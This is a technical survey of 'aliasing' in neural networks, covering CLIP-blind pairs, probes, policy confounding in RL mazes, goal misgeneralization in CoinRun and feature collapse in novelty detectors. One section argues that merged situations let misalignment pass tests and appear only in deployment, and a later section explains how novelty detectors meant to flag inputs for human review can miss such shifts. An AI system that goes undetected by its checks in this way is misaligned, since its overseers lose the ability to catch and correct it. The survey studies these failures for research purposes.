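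As a working definition, two situations are merged in a representation if a simple reader, such as a linear probe, can't reliably distinguish them at the precision the system runs at. If the reader can distinguish them but the system's output doesn't reflect the difference, the distinction is lost in use. How simple the reader should be is a matter of convention, so anyone claiming that a system merges two situations should specify the reader and precision assumed.

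### CLIP-blind pairs

Researchers often treat similar vectors as a sign that a network has merged two inputs. The best-known example involves CLIP, a pair of networks, one for images and one for captions, trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. Many vision-language models, which answer questions about images, use CLIP's image network to process the images.

In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched for pairs of images that look different but have nearly the same CLIP vector. They compared vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The images in a "CLIP-blind pair" have a similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, a network trained on images without captions. They wrote questions about 150 of these pairs, such as whether a dog is facing left or right.

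People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Models got credit for a pair only if they answered correctly for both images, which random guessing achieves 25% of the time. Most models at the time scored below that, while GPT-4V and Gemini scored above it but far below people. Two models that use CLIP's image network tended to do poorly on the same kinds of detail as CLIP, with a correlation above 0.7. However, there were only nine kinds of detail, and some of them may be hard for any model.

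Tong and colleagues conclude that CLIP's weaknesses carry over to the models that use it. But a similarity of 0.95 is weak evidence that two representations have merged. Two vectors of length 1 with this similarity are still 0.32 apart, which is far more than rounding error. For example, two vectors with 100 entries, each 1 or −1, that differ only in the last entry have a similarity of 0.98, yet that entry is always enough to distinguish them.

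Two photos of the same dog facing in opposite directions should have similar embeddings, because most of their content is the same. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) makes this point about images with opposite labels in general. A classifier needs a direction in the embedding space that matters for its task, and overall similarity doesn't show whether that direction exists.

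### What a language model can read from CLIP

Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, tested whether the information was really missing by comparing CLIP with LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model that uses CLIP's image network unchanged. One test used pairs of photos that differ only in whether an object is to the left or right of another. CLIP matched both photos to the correct captions in 1.9% of pairs, and LLaVA did so in 93.2%.

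CLIP was right on 49% of the individual photos, but it got both photos in a pair right far less often than the 25% expected from guessing. A system that picks the same caption for both photos would get half the photos right and never both in a pair, which is almost exactly what CLIP did. CLIP answered as if the two photos were the same, although its image network had kept the difference between them.

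However, LLaVA detected the difference using vectors other than the nearly identical ones. CLIP summarises each image in a single vector, and Li and colleagues note that Tong and colleagues measured similarity on this summary. LLaVA instead receives 576 vectors from the same network, one for each patch of the image. When Li and colleagues trained a version of LLaVA that received only the summary, it got 8.7% of the left–right pairs right, compared with 68.9% for a similarly trained version with the patches. So the summary may well lose the distinction in practice, even though the network as a whole keeps it.

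A single vector can hold the distinction if the network receives the relevant question before forming the vector. Li and colleagues turned LLaVA into a system like CLIP, which compares one vector for the image with one for the caption. The system matched 95.1% of the left–right pairs correctly when the prompt included a question about the image, but none when the prompt only asked it to represent the image. A network that summarises an image before it receives the task may discard details the task requires.

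LLaVA answered questions about 36% of CLIP-blind pairs correctly, compared with 14% for CLIP, but was still far behind people. Part of the remaining problem probably lies in the image network. *un²CLIP* (2025) retrained that network to capture more detail, and the network became better at matching such pairs to their captions. The language model can also make up for some weaknesses in its visual input. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (Takishita, Gala and colleagues, 2025) limited how much context the visual vectors could gather from one another and found that the language model could largely recover the lost performance.

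### Features that are present but unused

Image classifiers provided early evidence that networks often fail to use what they represent. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson studied a dataset in which most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. A standard classifier relies on the background and often mislabels a waterbird on land. They replaced only the trained network's last layer and trained the new layer on a small set of images in which the background no longer predicted the bird. This worked about as well on the difficult images as more elaborate methods that retrain the whole network.

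The network's internal vectors must therefore have carried enough information about the bird itself. The original last layer gave too much weight to the background, which had been a good predictor in training.

More recently, *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in vision-language models. Fu and colleagues tested the models on six tasks that depend on visual detail, such as matching a marked point in one image to the corresponding point in another. The models often did no better than chance, although their image networks had the information they needed. Probes at every layer were about as accurate as the image network itself. Fu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is the language model's ability to interpret what it receives.

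Later layers can lose information that earlier layers represent. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) measured how well a model's internal vectors could be used to divide an image into its parts. Performance rose through the first two-thirds of the language model's layers and then fell steeply. A probe that finds a distinction in the middle of a network therefore doesn't show that the distinction reaches the output.

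Two papers give further reasons why a model may not use information it has. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) finds that a model can fail to recognise something that both its vision and language components represent, if it was missing from the data used to train them together. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) reports that highlighting the image regions that the deeper layers already attended to improved the accuracy of several models without further training.

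The most detailed evidence comes from *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026), which asked seven language models to count the words in lists of 3 to 15 words. When a model answered incorrectly, a linear probe on its internal state recovered the correct count 85–96% of the time. A probe trained on shuffled labels was correct about 7% of the time, and always guessing the most common length would have been correct 11–26% of the time.

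Knowing that the count is present in a model doesn't tell us how to get the model to output it. Several of the models tended to give an even number when the right answer was odd. Reversing and halving the output of one late block in the network corrected 20–25% of these errors in two Qwen models, but only 5.5% in Gemma 2 27B. In a wider test on Qwen, the change corrected 84 wrong answers but made 182 correct answers wrong.

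In Venkatesh's experiment with the apples, a late block in Llama-3.2-1B also changed the leading candidate from 12 to 8. Switching the block off changed the wrong output, so the block helped cause it. But the leading candidate before the block wasn't the correct answer, 10, either. The probe found enough information to work out the count, which doesn't mean the model had already worked it out.

The probe might instead have succeeded by decoding the length of the prompt, because every extra apple made the prompt one token longer. Lists made of words with different numbers of tokens would separate prompt length from the number of apples. A good probe result needs this kind of check, as well as the shuffled labels that Ait Hou and colleagues used.

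### Telling the three places apart

Three interventions can help to locate the loss.

| Intervention | Lost at the input | Lost in the representation | Lost in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the missing information to the input | Can fix the failure | Adds nothing new, though a clearer format may help | Adds nothing new, though a clearer format may help |
| Probe the internal state | The probe fails | The probe fails | The probe succeeds |
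| Retrain only the output layer | No improvement | No improvement | Can fix the failure if the distinction reaches the output layer |

Restoring missing information to the input is usually the easiest fix to try, as when a blind judge is compared with an informed one. The added material must contain something new. Commas in a string of digits add no information about the number of digits, yet they kept Gemma's vectors apart. In Venkatesh's tests, commas between the words also let two of the three failing models count ten apples correctly. If a change of format is enough to fix a failure, the information was already in the input. A system may also have more than one problem and still ignore a fact after it is supplied.

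A probe should use the same precision as the system, and we should test it on cases it wasn't trained on. If it succeeds, the distinction is present at that point in the network. If it fails, the distinction may still be there in a form the probe can't detect, or the probe may have had too little data. Probing at several points narrows down where the loss occurs. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) probes vision-language models at the image network, the layer that connects it to the language model, and the language model's output.

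Retraining only the output layer tests whether the system could use the distinction with a small change. Accuracy can also rise because the new layer has a better default guess, so it's best to test on matched pairs and count a pair as correct only if both answers are right. If nothing improves, the distinction may be missing from the representation, or an earlier part of the network may have failed to pass it on.

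Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, shows how hard the result can be to interpret. Qwen3-8B had to count the animals or objects in a passage. Limited to the digits 1 to 9, it was right 13.7% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. When Garcia retrained only the nine rows of the output layer that score these digits, accuracy rose to 60.7%. The vector that reaches the output layer must therefore have carried much of the information about the count.

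But when the model could output any token, the retrained version was never right, compared with 7.2% of the time for the original. A small change to the attention layers, which move information between tokens, raised accuracy to about 96%. Garcia's probes had recovered the count almost perfectly, but they read an average of the vectors at the counted items' positions. The output layer reads only the vector at the end of the prompt, so a probe meant to explain the model's answer should read that vector too.

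## How aliasing differs from distribution shift

Distribution shift means that the situations a system meets in deployment, or their frequencies, differ from those in training. We can detect it by comparing the two sets of situations, without knowing anything about the system. Aliasing occurs when a particular system can't tell two situations apart, regardless of how common either one is. Each problem can therefore occur without the other. For example, a system that can tell apart every situation it met in training may still fail when it meets different ones in deployment.

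The robot that moves sealed boxes, one in a thousand of which contains glass, can illustrate all four combinations:

| | The mix of boxes stays the same | The mix of boxes changes |
|---|---|---|
| The robot can recognise glass | It handles every box correctly | A new client sends more glass, and the robot still handles every box correctly |
| The robot can't recognise glass | It breaks one box in a thousand, as it did in training | It breaks one box in twenty |

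A shift can also do harm without any aliasing. Suppose the robot starts to receive boxes of potted plants. It may detect that these are unlike anything in its training, but not have learned to keep them upright. Similarly, an LLM judge that grades student work less accurately than machine-written text isn't necessarily treating different inputs as the same.

### Dividing the loss between shift and aliasing

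Suppose a robot can't tell which boxes contain glass and has learned to handle every box roughly. Handling glass roughly incurs a loss of 100, and handling an ordinary box gently incurs a loss of 1. If the share of boxes containing glass rises from p = 0.001 to p = 0.05 and the robot still handles every box roughly, it loses 0.05 × 100 = 5 per box on average.

Retraining the robot on the new mix would teach it to handle every box gently. It would then waste time on the 95% of boxes without glass, for an average loss of 0.95. A robot that could recognise glass would lose nothing. The loss of 5 therefore has two parts:

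5 = (5 − 0.95) + (0.95 − 0) = 4.05 + 0.95.

The shift accounts for 4.05, which retraining would remove. Aliasing accounts for the other 0.95, which remains until the robot can recognise glass. The same calculation for other shares of glass gives:

| Share of glass | Loss of the unchanged robot | Loss after retraining, still merging | Due to shift | Due to aliasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
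| 0.9% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 5% | 5 | 0.95 | 4.05 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 50 | 0.5 | 49.5 | 0.5 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

When the share of boxes containing glass rises to 0.9%, the loss becomes nine times as large, but retraining doesn't help because rough handling is still the better single action for all boxes. When every box contains glass, there are no longer two kinds of box to distinguish, so retraining removes the whole loss.

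How the loss divides between aliasing and distribution shift depends on which remedy we try first. If the robot had been able to recognise glass from the start, and had learned to handle it gently, the shift would have caused no loss. Either remedy would remove 4.05 of the loss, but only recognising glass would remove the other 0.95. Aliasing therefore played a role in the larger part too.

### The argument that aliasing hides misalignment

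Merging and shift together could make a system misaligned in a way that its developers don't notice. The argument has five premises:

1. The system merges two situations that call for different behaviour.
2. Training barely penalises this, because one of the situations is rare or absent.
3. The system therefore learns the behaviour that suits the common situation.
4. In deployment, the other situation arrives.
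5. The system then acts competently but wrongly.

If all five are true, tests that resemble training will give the system good marks until the other situation arrives.

A rare situation can determine what a policy learns if the penalty for getting it wrong is large enough. If the penalty for breaking glass were 10,000 instead of 100, the robot would learn to handle everything gently, which would be slow but safe.

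The other situation may also never arrive, in which case merging the two is a harmless abstraction. A system that acts wrongly may just be incompetent, like the robot that breaks glass. The remaining premises, that systems do merge such situations and that training allows this, need experimental evidence.

### Policy confounding in the Frozen T-Maze

An agent's own learning can make a situation rare. *Bad Habits*, by Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), demonstrates this in a small grid world called the Frozen T-Maze. The agent starts on the left, where it receives a green or purple signal, and must cross to the right and enter the goal of the same colour. The reward is 1 for the correct goal, −1 for the wrong goal and −0.1 for each step. The agent always observes its position, but it receives the signal only at the start and has to remember it.

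The agent learns to take a separate route for each colour, for instance along the top for green and along the bottom for purple. Its position then reveals what the signal was, so it can ignore the signal after the first step and still reach the correct goal every time.

To test whether agents rely on their position instead of the signal, Suau and colleagues added a patch of ice that pushes the agent from one route to the other. An agent that still uses the signal can recover, but one that relies on its position will go to the wrong goal.

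A representation is *Markov* if it preserves rewards and transitions, which is the strictest of the five grades of merging. It is *π-Markov* if it preserves them for the states that the policy π visits and the actions π takes there. In the Frozen T-Maze, position and signal together are Markov. Once the agent has settled on its two routes, position alone is π-Markov from the first step onwards. Position is then adequate on the policy's own path, but not elsewhere in the maze.

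Suppose the agent is at the green goal. If it followed its usual policy, the signal must have been green, so the reward is 1. If something else put it there, the reward could be 1 or −1. Suau and colleagues write this as

R^π(green goal) = 1, but R^π(do(green goal)) = ±1,

where "do" means putting the agent in that position whatever the signal was. They call the problem *policy confounding*, because the policy creates a correlation between position and signal that the maze itself doesn't have. They prove that if a representation can leave out something on the policy's path that the full task requires, the policy has confounded it.

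### How the agent loses the signal

Suau and colleagues trained agents with two standard algorithms, PPO and DQN. PPO is *on-policy*, meaning it learns only from experience gathered with its current policy. DQN is *off-policy* and keeps learning from a buffer of past experience, including experience from earlier policies.

At first, the PPO agents improved in both the ordinary maze and the one with ice. Once they committed to particular routes, they got worse in the icy maze but continued to do well in the ordinary one. DQN agents did well in both mazes long after they had settled on a policy.

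DQN did well on the ice when its replay buffer held 100,000 steps, but its performance declined when the buffer held only 10,000, because recent experience from very similar policies soon filled the smaller buffer. Even with the small buffer, performance didn't decline if DQN kept taking 10% of its actions at random. Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones also stopped it from getting worse.

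The researchers also measured directly how much the PPO policy depended on the signal. They gave the network the same recent observations twice, once with the signal switched from green to purple, and compared the action probabilities. Before training, the switch made almost no difference. After 10,000 steps, it changed the probabilities a great deal near the goals. By 100,000 steps, that effect had disappeared, and the switch changed the probabilities only at the start.

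So the agent learned to use the signal near the goals and then stopped using it. The network received the agent's last ten observations, which still included the signal on a direct route, so the distinction wasn't lost at the input. But the test measures only the output, so it can't show whether the network stopped representing the signal or still represented it but didn't use it.

### How much does training penalise the merging?

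Random actions didn't help in Key2Door, a corridor with a key near the left end and a door at the right end. The agent normally picks up the key on its way, so it can treat being near the door as proof that it has the key. If it starts near the door without the key, it tries to open the door and fails.

*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) calculates how often an agent near the door lacks the key. It lacks the key on 16.8% of visits if it chooses the best action half the time, 6.9% if it does so 60% of the time, and almost none at 90%. In a corridor with two actions, an agent still chooses the best action about 90% of the time when 20% of its actions are replaced with random ones. It is therefore almost never near the door without the key, which probably explains why the random actions failed.

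The same figures show how weak the training penalty for merging can become as the agent gets better at the task. Near the door without the key, the agent should turn back. At 60%, the expected loss from ignoring the key is 0.274 × 0.069, or about 0.019 per visit. At 90%, it is below 0.0004.

The learning algorithm can partly make up for this. Many algorithms, including PPO, adjust a policy according to an action's *advantage*, which is its value minus the average value in the situation as the agent represents it. If the representation includes only position and the agent chooses well 90% of the time, moving right near the door with the key has an advantage of 0.006, because that is what usually happens there, while moving right without the key has an advantage of −0.994. Each rare mistake therefore affects learning much more than each move right with the key.

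Most versions of PPO rescale the advantages in each batch of experience, and Suau suspected that this removes the effect. PPO agents trained without rescaling did well in the altered versions of all three test mazes, while those trained with it did badly in the altered Key2Door. Larger batches helped agents trained on raw action values in two of the mazes but had little effect in the Frozen T-Maze.

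These experiments support the premise that training barely penalises some harmful merging, although the size of the penalty depends on the algorithm. Suau designed the mazes to expose the problem and draws no conclusions about more complex tasks.

### New trajectories and new environments

Suau and colleagues distinguish new paths through a familiar environment from new environments. Their example is an office robot that fetches coffee and makes copies. It always takes a corridor to the coffee machine, although it could take a longer route through the printer room, which it enters only to make copies. When the corridor is blocked, the robot goes through the printer room and comes back with a copy instead of a coffee.

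A robot that slips on a wet floor, or has to fetch a glass of water for the first time, faces distribution shift, because its training environment contained no wet floors or glasses of water. In the printer room example, the robot could always have entered the room with an order for coffee, but it had stopped doing so.

New paths and new environments are both distribution shifts, but they need different remedies. Developers can address new paths by producing the missing cases in the original environment, for example by starting the robot in unusual places or making it take random detours. Preparing for a new environment requires anticipating what will change. Random detours may be dangerous outside a simulator, and too much randomness can change which policy is best.

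### CoinRun: failing to detect the coin, or ignoring it

The best-known example of an agent that acts competently but wrongly after a shift comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 100,000 generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agents still avoided enemies and obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

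Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization has occurred if an agent earns little reward after a distribution shift and a model of an agent pursuing some goal explains its behaviour better than a model of a policy with no goal. They tried this definition on artificial paths through a grid. A path to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while a mostly random path had a probability of 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in more complex environments.

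An agent that behaves the same whether or not there is a coin on a nearby ledge has merged the two situations in its behaviour. This could happen because the network doesn't represent a coin on the ledge, or because it represents the coin but doesn't use that information.

The agents' scores don't settle whether the coin influenced them. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) reports that a similar agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a simple program that kept moving right, with random jumps, got it in 55.50%. The agent's small lead might come only from its skill at avoiding monsters. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would run into the coin by accident if the coin were invisible. Their agents missed the visible coin less often than that estimate implied, so the coin seems to have had some influence.

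Langosco and colleagues also examined the critic, the part of the agent's network that estimates value. Over 950 images, its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The estimates were highest just before the end wall. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it in all 114 trials, so the policy and the critic had apparently learned different substitutes for the coin.

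However, an agent trained on ordinary CoinRun levels can represent coins. *Understanding RL Vision* identified a feature in such a network that responds to coins. The network once mistook a yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin, and its estimate of success rose from 95% to 98%.

jbkjr and Langosco (2021), in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, tested that same network with the coin moved, and it also ran past the coin. The coin now generally made no positive contribution to the value estimate. Several features responded to coins, but in combination with other things such as buzzsaws or coloured ground. The authors call these results somewhat inconclusive.

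Jacob Hilton, who co-wrote *Understanding RL Vision*, suggested that the coin feature may respond less strongly when the coin is in an unusual place, or that later layers may give the feature less weight. Hilton thought it was probably a mixture of both. In the terms used here, the distinction might be partly lost in the representation and partly lost in how later layers use it. Hilton also noted that the test levels came from a slightly different version of the game, so the coin's position was not the only thing that changed.

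### A clearer case in a maze

Another agent from the same project is a clearer case. It learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in or near the top right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found eleven channels halfway through the network that track the position of the cheese. They replaced these channels' activity with activity from a maze where the cheese was in a different place. In 40% of 200 mazes, this changed the agent's preferred action at the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. Activity from another maze with the cheese in the same place changed it in only 11%. So the network represents the cheese even in unusual places, and the representation affects its choices,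 but not reliably.

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* traces part of the failure to a channel in the last convolutional layer. In mazes like those in training, strong activity in this channel almost always means the route to the cheese goes up. In other mazes, the channel is often just as active when the route to the corner goes up. Among the other mazes where activity was strong at the point where the two routes separate, the agent went up in 95%, but the cheese was in that direction in only 39%.

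The channel therefore merges two situations that earlier channels help to separate. Switching it off in mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner raised the agent's success rate from 40% to 52%. Many other channels also influence the agent's direction, so this channel explains only part of the failure.

The question remains open for CoinRun. Training a probe to locate the coin in levels with random coin positions would help answer it, as would retraining only the last layer of the policy on such levels.

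### Is aliasing just underspecified training?

A sceptic could say that aliasing is only a new name for *underspecification*, where several rules fit the training data equally well but differ elsewhere. In CoinRun, the intended rule, "go to the coin", earns the same reward as "go to the right" on every training level, so the data provide no basis for preferring it. Langosco and colleagues describe their results in terms of underspecification.

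For CoinRun, the objection is largely right. Armstrong and colleagues let an algorithm compare the training levels with unlabelled images from levels where the coin had been moved. The algorithm produced two possible reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person then chose between them, providing a single bit of information. After further training on the chosen function, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels, up from 59.13%. An agent that pursued both functions equally, with no human choice, got it in 65.42%.

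We could also describe almost any failure to generalise as merging a new situation with an old one. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent that had learned to find a yellow diagonal line usually chose a yellow gem over a red diagonal line. Saying that it merged the gem with the yellow line adds nothing to saying that it chose by colour, unless we know where in the network the merging happened.

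Still, aliasing and underspecification can occur separately. The compass in McCallum's maze hides a distinction no matter how clearly the training data show which route is better. In the Frozen T-Maze, the agent's early experience was varied enough to teach it to use the signal, and it learned to do so but later stopped. Its recent experience was underspecified, but its training as a whole wasn't. A larger buffer helped DQN by keeping the old experience available, without adding any new kind of data.

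Aliasing is a system's failure to tell states apart, whereas underspecification concerns what the data leave open. When both are present, more informative data may be enough to fix the problem, but data alone won't help if the system can't receive or represent the distinction.

### Why novelty detectors can miss the shift

Developers may use a novelty detector to flag unfamiliar inputs for a person to check. Many detectors measure how far the network's internal vector φ(x) is from the vectors of the training data. If an unfamiliar input x′ and a familiar input x have the same vector, any detector that uses only this vector must give them the same score. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) makes this point about detectors that measure how densely the training data surround a vector. The aliasing that leads to a wrong action can therefore also keep the detector from flagging the input.

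van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, study this problem, known as feature collapse. In the method they examine, part of the training objective rewards the network for making the vectors of different inputs more alike. Nothing stops it from placing unfamiliar inputs among the familiar ones.

Their remedy is to make distances between vectors roughly follow distances between inputs:

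ℓ · ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖, with ℓ > 0.

The upper limit keeps the network from overreacting to small changes. The lower limit prevents it from merging different inputs.

They trained networks on photos of ten kinds of object and tested whether the networks' uncertainty could identify photos of house numbers as unfamiliar. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar image as more unusual than a random familiar one. One method scored 0.498 without the constraint, no better than guessing, and 0.959 with it. The unconstrained network still classified 93.6% of the familiar photos correctly, so its accuracy did not reveal the problem.

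The comparison changed the type of network as well as adding the constraint, so the constraint may not explain all of the improvement. A second method scored 0.876 without the constraint. Feature collapse is therefore a risk of this kind of training, but it doesn't always prevent detection.

### Training on a narrow domain

*Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) argues that training on a narrow range of inputs makes the problem worse. For example, a network trained to classify types of colon tissue receives only images of colon tissue. Knowing that an image shows tissue doesn't help distinguish the types, so nothing in training leads the network to represent that fact. But a detector needs it to recognise a handwritten digit as out of place.

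Their proof assumes that training minimises

I(x; z) − β · I(z; y),

where x is the image, z is the internal vector, y is the label and β sets the balance. The first term penalises keeping information about the image, and the second rewards keeping information about the label. Information that is independent of the label adds to the penalty and earns nothing. A representation that minimises this objective, and keeps everything relevant to the label, therefore contains no information about the domain.

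Real networks don't compress this thoroughly. Yang and colleagues tested them on eleven narrow datasets and measured each detector's false-positive rate with its true-positive rate set to 95%. Perfect detection gives 0%, and guessing gives 95%. For a network trained on colon tissue, a detector called ReAct had a false-positive rate of 39% on unfamiliar types of tissue and 61% on entirely different images, such as digits and street scenes, which a person would find easier to reject.

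Yang and colleagues then added a filter that uses DINOv2, a network trained on a much wider range of images. The filter rejects an image if its DINOv2 vector is far from those of the training images. This cut the 61% to 0.7% and left performance on unfamiliar tissue almost unchanged. DINOv2 wasn't enough on its own, because its rate on unfamiliar tissue was 67%.

The original network retained some of the information. Another detector, which measures distances between that network's vectors, had a rate of only 12.5% on the entirely different images, so much of ReAct's failure must come from how it used the network. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure the information directly, and that a detector may perform badly because it uses the information it has inefficiently.

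No filter of this kind would help the robot with the sealed boxes, because its sensors give the same readings whether 0.1% or 5% of the boxes contain glass. Someone would have to open boxes or count breakages to notice the shift.

### More data of the same kind

Collecting more data is a standard way to improve a model, and it works well for completing ordinary CoinRun levels. In *Understanding RL Vision*, agents trained on 100 levels completed 62–64% of new levels with the coin in its usual place, while agents trained on 100,000 levels completed about 99%. But Langosco and colleagues' agents, also trained on 100,000 levels, still ran past the coin when it was moved. Going right had led to the coin in every training level.

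A small amount of different data had a much larger effect. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels, the agents became far more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the last 20% of each level learned to find them anywhere. The maze agent needed more variety, and kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large area.

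More data of the same kind can't correct a policy for a shift that the data don't contain. If the robot trained on a million more boxes with the old share of glass, it would still learn that rough handling is best. More data also can't supply a distinction that the robot's sensors miss. More data can help when the rare situation occurs in the data and the system can recognise it, but has seen too few examples to learn what to do. About one box in a thousand contains glass, so going from a thousand boxes to a million increases the number of glass examples from about one to about a thousand.

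## Policies: how training merges situations, and agents that act on too little context

A policy can merge two situations even if its inputs distinguish them and it has been trained on both many times. Training changes a network only where its output affects the training score. If two situations call for the same action, a network can represent them identically without immediately lowering that score, even if the difference matters elsewhere.

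### Recurrent networks in McCallum's maze

El Asri and Trischler tested this in McCallum's maze, but without the compass. Their recurrent networks received the true junction at every step and summarised the history in a vector of two numbers. They trained most of the networks with REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method that makes an action more likely if a high total reward followed it and less likely if the total was negative. For each setting, they trained 50 networks for 2,000 round trips each, from different random starting points.

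The table shows how many networks failed to learn the best route. LSTM and GRU are two common types of recurrent network.

| Training method | LSTM failures | GRU failures |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 14 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| REINFORCE with a bonus for varied actions | 6 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| REINFORCE with a value estimate from a separate network | 17 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| REINFORCE with a value estimate from the same network | 11 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
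| DQN, which learns action values | 5 of 50 | 2 of 50 |

With plain REINFORCE, 28% of the LSTMs and 20% of the GRUs failed. Every network that failed learned to turn right twice, the same route as an agent with only a compass. For DQN, the paper's text reports failure rates of 4% and 2%, even lower than those in its table. El Asri and Trischler attribute those failures to too little exploration.

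The distance between the network's vectors for the two far junctions, x₁ and x₂, quickly fell to zero in a run that failed. In a run that succeeded, the distance grew at first, and as it grew the network became more likely to take the better route. Later the distance shrank again, which did no harm because the network no longer visited x₁. A small distance at the end of training is therefore not a sign of failure.

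Given these rewards, merging could keep a network on the worse route. Suppose the network turns right with the same probability p at both far junctions. Starting with a left turn then earns −2 + 2.3p on average, and starting with a right turn earns −1.5 + 1.7p, so left is better only when p is above 5/6. A network that begins at p = 0.5 therefore first learns to start with a right turn. If it settles on this before p reaches 5/6, it will rarely go left again and may never learn that left has become better.

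A network that distinguishes the junctions can learn faster at x₂, where the choice of turn matters more. If it turned right 75% of the time at x₂ and 70% at x₁, it would already do better by starting left.

To test whether the shared best action caused the failures, El Asri and Trischler reversed the rewards at x₁ so that the two junctions had different best turns. The LSTM then never failed, and the GRU failed in 4 of 50 runs. This supports their explanation, but the reversal also makes the better route easier to find, because even a network that merged the junctions would now prefer that route once p rose above 0.55. Some of the improvement may therefore be unrelated to merging.

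The problem was much worse when each action consisted of two tokens. A GRU failed in 46 of 50 runs when the same two-token answers were best at both junctions. It failed in 15 when the best answers at the two junctions shared only their first token, and in 5 when the first tokens differed. Dialogue systems also produce replies token by token, and many different replies begin with the same word.

El Asri and Trischler found a similar pattern in a text game where the agent had to move shampoo from a chest in one room to a chest in another. The solution takes 11 commands and includes "go west" twice. After the first, the agent has to fetch a key and return east. After the second, it has to open a chest and put the shampoo in. As the agent's vectors for these two moments grew closer, the agent became more likely to go east at the end instead of putting the shampoo away. Without a bonus for varied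 actions, 45 of 50 agents failed, compared with 3 when the bonus was combined with a value estimate.

In all these experiments, the network received the information it needed to tell the situations apart. The shrinking distances suggest that its representation lost the distinction, or nearly lost it, but confirming that would require a probe. The networks were also very small. Two simpler models without memory never failed in the maze, and El Asri and Trischler concluded that the problem was specific to recurrent networks.

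### What value-based and policy-based agents treat as similar

In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) find a related difference in larger, non-recurrent networks. They trained agents to reach a goal in a branching maze that neuroscientists have used to study mice. One agent learned action values with DQN, and the other used PPO, which trains the policy directly. The two networks were identical up to the output layers, and both agents solved the maze.

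Halvagal and colleagues compared two ways of grouping positions in the maze, by shared best move and by equivalence in the structure of the task, as with mirror images. Equivalent positions are equally far from the goal but may need different moves. DQN gave similar vectors to equivalent positions but not to those that only shared a best move, while PPO did the reverse.

The two groupings overlap little enough for the comparison to be informative. About 30% of all pairs of positions shared a best move, but only 5% of those pairs were also equivalent.

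The DQN and PPO agents also collected data differently, which mattered in the work on policy confounding. To check whether this explained their different representations, Halvagal and colleagues trained a third agent with SARSA, which learns values like DQN but collects data like PPO. Its representation resembled DQN's, so the learning objective was probably the main cause.

PPO also trains a value estimate, which here shared most of the network with the policy, yet the policy still dominated the representation. A shared value estimate prevented every failure of the GRU in El Asri and Trischler's maze, but it evidently doesn't always make a network organise situations by value.

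Learning values also does not guarantee that a network separates situations that need different actions. In the branching maze, 38% of the equivalent pairs needed different moves. DQN represented these pairs as similar but kept enough of a difference to choose correctly.

Both agents solved the maze, so their groupings were harmless there, but a grouping that suits one task may hurt performance when the task changes. When Halvagal and colleagues moved agents from one Atari game to another, DQN generally benefited from its earlier training, while PPO mostly gained nothing or got worse. This doesn't establish that the groupings caused the difference, because the algorithms differ in other ways that could affect transfer.

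They also gave the maze to a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, as text. Positions with the same best move had similar vectors however the prompt described the maze. Equivalent positions had noticeably similar vectors only when the prompt drew the maze as a tree, not when it listed the same connections one by one. The format of the input can therefore affect which situations a language model treats as similar.

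### Training objectives that permit harmful merging

Developers sometimes train a representation on a separate objective and then learn a policy from it. If the representation can merge two important situations and still score equally well on that objective, the policy may be unable to distinguish them.

Rakelly and colleagues analysed three such objectives. Let Z be the current representation, Z′ a later one, and A the action taken between them. As before, I measures how much knowing one quantity narrows down another.

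| Objective to maximise | What it rewards | Permits harmful merging? |
|---|---|---|
| I(Z′; Z, A) | Predicting what comes next from the present and the action | No |
| I(Z′; Z) | Predicting what comes next from the present alone | Yes |
| I(A; Z′ given Z) | Working out which action was taken | Yes |

The second objective halved the return in the four-state problem. An agent that acts at random there reaches the same next states with the same probabilities from two of the states, so those two look equivalent when the action is ignored. But the action that leads to the reward from one leads elsewhere from the other.

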